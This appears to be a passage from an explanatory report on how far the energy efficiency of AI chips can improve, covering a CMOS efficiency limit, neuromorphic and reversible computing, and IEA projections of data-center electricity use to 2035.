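Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors. They added up the energy that transistors and wires need for one 4-bit FLOP:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

Wire capacitance is the capacitance per meter multiplied by the average wire length and the number of wires charged. Leakage was calculated separately and found to be small enough to ignore. Each remaining quantity was given a range for the best chip that manufacturers might ever make.

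| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Capacitance per meter of wire | 20 pF | 200 pF |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The low figure of 30 switches is for a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch. The high figure includes control circuits. Transistors can in theory work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage their "on" current would be only about four times their "off" current. Ho and colleagues think correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy saving, so they set the minimum at 0.1 volts.

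The midpoint of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for both the transistors and the wires. Since the wires account for about half the energy, better transistors alone could at most double efficiency from that point.

The team then ran a simulation that drew random values from all the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. If the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

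Newer chips have achieved some of this gain. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, which leaves a factor of about 130 to gain. At 4 bits, Rubin is 240 to 310 times below the limit. The gap is larger at 4 bits because real chips save less energy from low precision than the square rule implies. On the B200, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per FLOP by a factor of 4 instead of the 16 expected under that rule.

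The estimate is probably too optimistic for complete computers. It assumes that wires inside the arithmetic circuits are representative, but many programs use most of their energy fetching data from memory outside the chip.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) also misreport the result in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, citing Ho and colleagues for a minimum of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. Rubin's rated energy use is already below that supposed minimum, at 50 to 70 femtojoules per 4-bit FLOP.

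The limit on efficiency also restricts how cheap computation can become. In 2023, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, according to Ho and colleagues, but users would still have to pay for power even if chips became almost free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the central estimate of the limit, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10²² 16-bit FLOP.

### Converting the remaining gain into years

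If efficiency grows by a fraction *e* each year, the time needed to use up a remaining factor *F* is

years = ln *F* / ln(1 + *e*)

A 200-fold gain at 40 percent a year takes ln 200 / ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038.

| Remaining gain | At 30% a year | At 40% a year | At 55% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 14 years | 11 years | 8 years |
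| 200-fold | 20 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| 1,000-fold | 26 years | 21 years | 16 years |

Efficiency grows exponentially, so the large uncertainty about its limit makes a fairly small difference to when that limit would be reached. At 40 percent growth a year, a remaining gain of 1,000-fold would take only about ten years longer to achieve than one of 40-fold.

These are probably the earliest dates, since progress is likely to slow as chips approach the limit. It may already be slowing. From the H100 to the B200, efficiency at 16 bits rose about 26 percent a year. At that rate, the remaining 130-fold gain would take until about 2045.

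### Stacked chips and optical links

Some new designs aim to reduce the energy used to move data. Ho and colleagues report that reading one bit from main memory typically takes about 5 picojoules, while sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6. Stacking memory on top of the processor makes the connections between them much shorter. If half of a computer's energy went to reading memory, and stacking cut the energy per bit from 5 picojoules to 0.6, total energy use would fall by 44 percent. Spencer and Singh caution that stacked chips are harder to manufacture, and also harder to cool because they produce more heat in the same area.

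Optical links carry data as light, which takes less energy than electrical signals over longer distances. According to Spencer and Singh, manufacturers have begun producing switches with built-in optics to connect server racks, and optical links between individual chips are expected from about 2027 or 2028. At sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, switches and other equipment outside the servers add about 14 percent to the servers' power, so even eliminating that extra power would save only an eighth of the computing equipment's electricity. Optical links inside servers could save more, but nobody yet knows how much optics will save across whole data centers.

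### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. They keep memory beside the circuits that use it, and many send signals only when an artificial neuron "fires", so inactive parts use little energy. Some also calculate inside the memory. IBM's HERMES research chip, for example, uses the electrical properties of its memory cells to multiply numbers.

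Katti and colleagues compare several of these chips with the H100.

| Chip | Power | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 2.3 W | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 0.7 W | 6.4 |
| IBM HERMES | 6.5 W | 2.5–9.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 5.7 |

The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them, it would be about 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule. According to its specifications, Rubin performs 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit FLOP per joule, so Loihi 2 no longer has a clear advantage on this measure. The chips also perform different kinds of operations, so the measure is a weak guide to the energy needed for a real task.

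Neuromorphic chips are most promising for small devices that process sensor data continuously. Researchers have used Intel's first Loihi chip to control an insect-sized drone. Katti and colleagues do not expect data centers to install neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's GPUs soon, because neural networks that communicate through spikes are hard to train and the software is immature. The memory cells in analog chips such as HERMES also vary too much.

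### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backward, so in principle it could use less energy per operation than the limit.

Saving energy this way also requires different circuits. An ordinary transistor suddenly connects a wire to the full supply voltage, which turns half of the energy supplied into heat. If the voltage rises gradually, less energy becomes heat, and the circuit can later return most of the stored charge to the power supply. Charging the wire ten times more slowly cuts the heat roughly tenfold. But the chip then needs more circuits to do the same work per second, and the equipment that recovers the charge also loses energy.

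Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs from their estimate, partly because keeping signals synchronized would require substantial circuit redesign. The experiments on single bits support the physics but do not show that a complete reversible processor would save energy.

### The IEA's four cases

Long-range forecasts of computing's electricity use can be badly wrong, as Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast was. The IEA therefore publishes four cases instead of a single forecast. The table gives the figures for all data centers in 2035 from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025). The Base Case figure is calculated from the IEA's statement that the Lift-Off Case is about 45 percent higher.

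| Case | Main assumption | Electricity in 2035 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends and supply limits | about 1,200 TWh | 2.5-fold |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, fewer bottlenecks | over 1,700 TWh | 3.5-fold |
| High Efficiency | Same services as Base, better efficiency | about 970 TWh | 2.0-fold |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, construction delays | about 700 TWh | 1.4-fold |

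Electricity use levels off only in the Headwinds Case. In that case, the amount of computing equipment stops growing after 2030, and more efficient replacements do more work on about the same electricity, much as in the 2010s.

The IEA has changed its projection of electricity use by data centres in 2030 only slightly. The projection published in 2025 was 945 TWh, and Spencer and Singh gave 950 TWh in 2026. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That would be about twice the 485 TWh used in 2025, or growth of 16 percent a year.

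### How efficiency enters the projections

The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, not from an estimate of how much computation people will want. In the Base Case, shipments of AI accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and electricity use at AI-focused data centers triples, from 155 to about 465 TWh. In such a model, a more efficient chip with the same rated power increases the computation that the projected servers perform, but saves electricity only if companies then buy fewer servers.

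The amount of computation equals electricity use multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency rises 30 to 40 percent a year, it improves 3.7- to 5.4-fold in five years. Tripling electricity use over the same period, as in the Base Case, would then allow 11 to 16 times as much AI computation, or growth of 62 to 74 percent a year. New computing capacity has recently grown about 150 percent a year, so the Base Case implies a sharp slowdown. If AI computation instead grew 150 percent a year and efficiency 40 percent, AI-focused data centers would use about 2,800 TWh in 2030, six times the Base Case figure.

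The High Efficiency Case covers only a small part of the uncertainty about efficiency. Its electricity use in 2035 is a little under a fifth lower than in the Base Case. Efficiency would need to grow only about 2 percent a year faster over ten years to produce that difference. Published estimates of efficiency growth for AI hardware differ by much more, ranging from 30 to 55 percent a year.

### Price, income and demand

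Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to an economic model of the US in which demand for computation depends on its price and people's income. In their model, if efficiency stays fixed, AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050.

The team then varied the price elasticity of demand between 0.2 and 1.2 (minus signs omitted), which changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent. The assumed response of demand to income had a far larger effect. The main scenario assumes that a 1 percent rise in income raises demand for AI computation by 2.5 percent. Increasing that figure to 3.5 percent raised mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent.

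Price elasticity had little effect in this test because Kim and colleagues kept efficiency fixed, so computation did not become cheaper through better chips. Elasticity matters a great deal when prices fall sharply, so this result does not show that rebound is small. The next table applies the rebound formula to a tenfold improvement in both price and efficiency.

| Price elasticity | Computation | Electricity use |
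|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | down 84% |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | down 50% |
| 1.2 | 16-fold | up 58% |

The model also seems to underestimate other sources of growth. If efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, the model projects such a large fall in electricity use that Kim and colleagues call their own result implausible. Pilz and colleagues measured the same rate of efficiency improvement for leading AI supercomputers, yet the power use of those machines nearly doubled every year. If incomes grow 2 percent a year, the main scenario's income effect raises demand for computation by only about 5 percent a year. Recent growth came mostly from new abilities and investment, which an income effect cannot represent well.

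### When supply limits electricity use

The main reason to expect slower growth is that companies may not be able to build and power data centers fast enough. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. They cite analysts who estimate that high-bandwidth memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

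Companies have announced far more data center capacity than the grid can currently supply. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the *World Energy Outlook* counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Running those sites continuously at full power would take 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centers used in 2025. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that in some major markets, planned data centers would need more power than their entire market's current peak demand.

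Many of these projects will never be built. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Spencer and Singh warn that connection requests are an unreliable guide to future demand.

When power is the limit, efficiency determines how much computation can be done. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates the effect on AI training. Suppose a company has done one year's worth of computation and then uses the same amount of power for ten more years. Without efficiency gains, its total reaches 11 times the first year's computation. If efficiency doubles every two years, it reaches about 90 times.

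The benefit to the model is smaller, because a model's prediction error falls slowly as computation increases. In Lu's example, the part of the error that more training can remove is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.063. After the ten years, this part has fallen 14 percent without efficiency gains and 25 percent with them. Halving this part of the error would take about 60,000 times as much computation, or almost 16 doublings. The central estimate by Ho and colleagues allows only about seven more doublings of hardware efficiency at 16 bits after the B200. The rest would have to come from more electricity, lower precision or better software.
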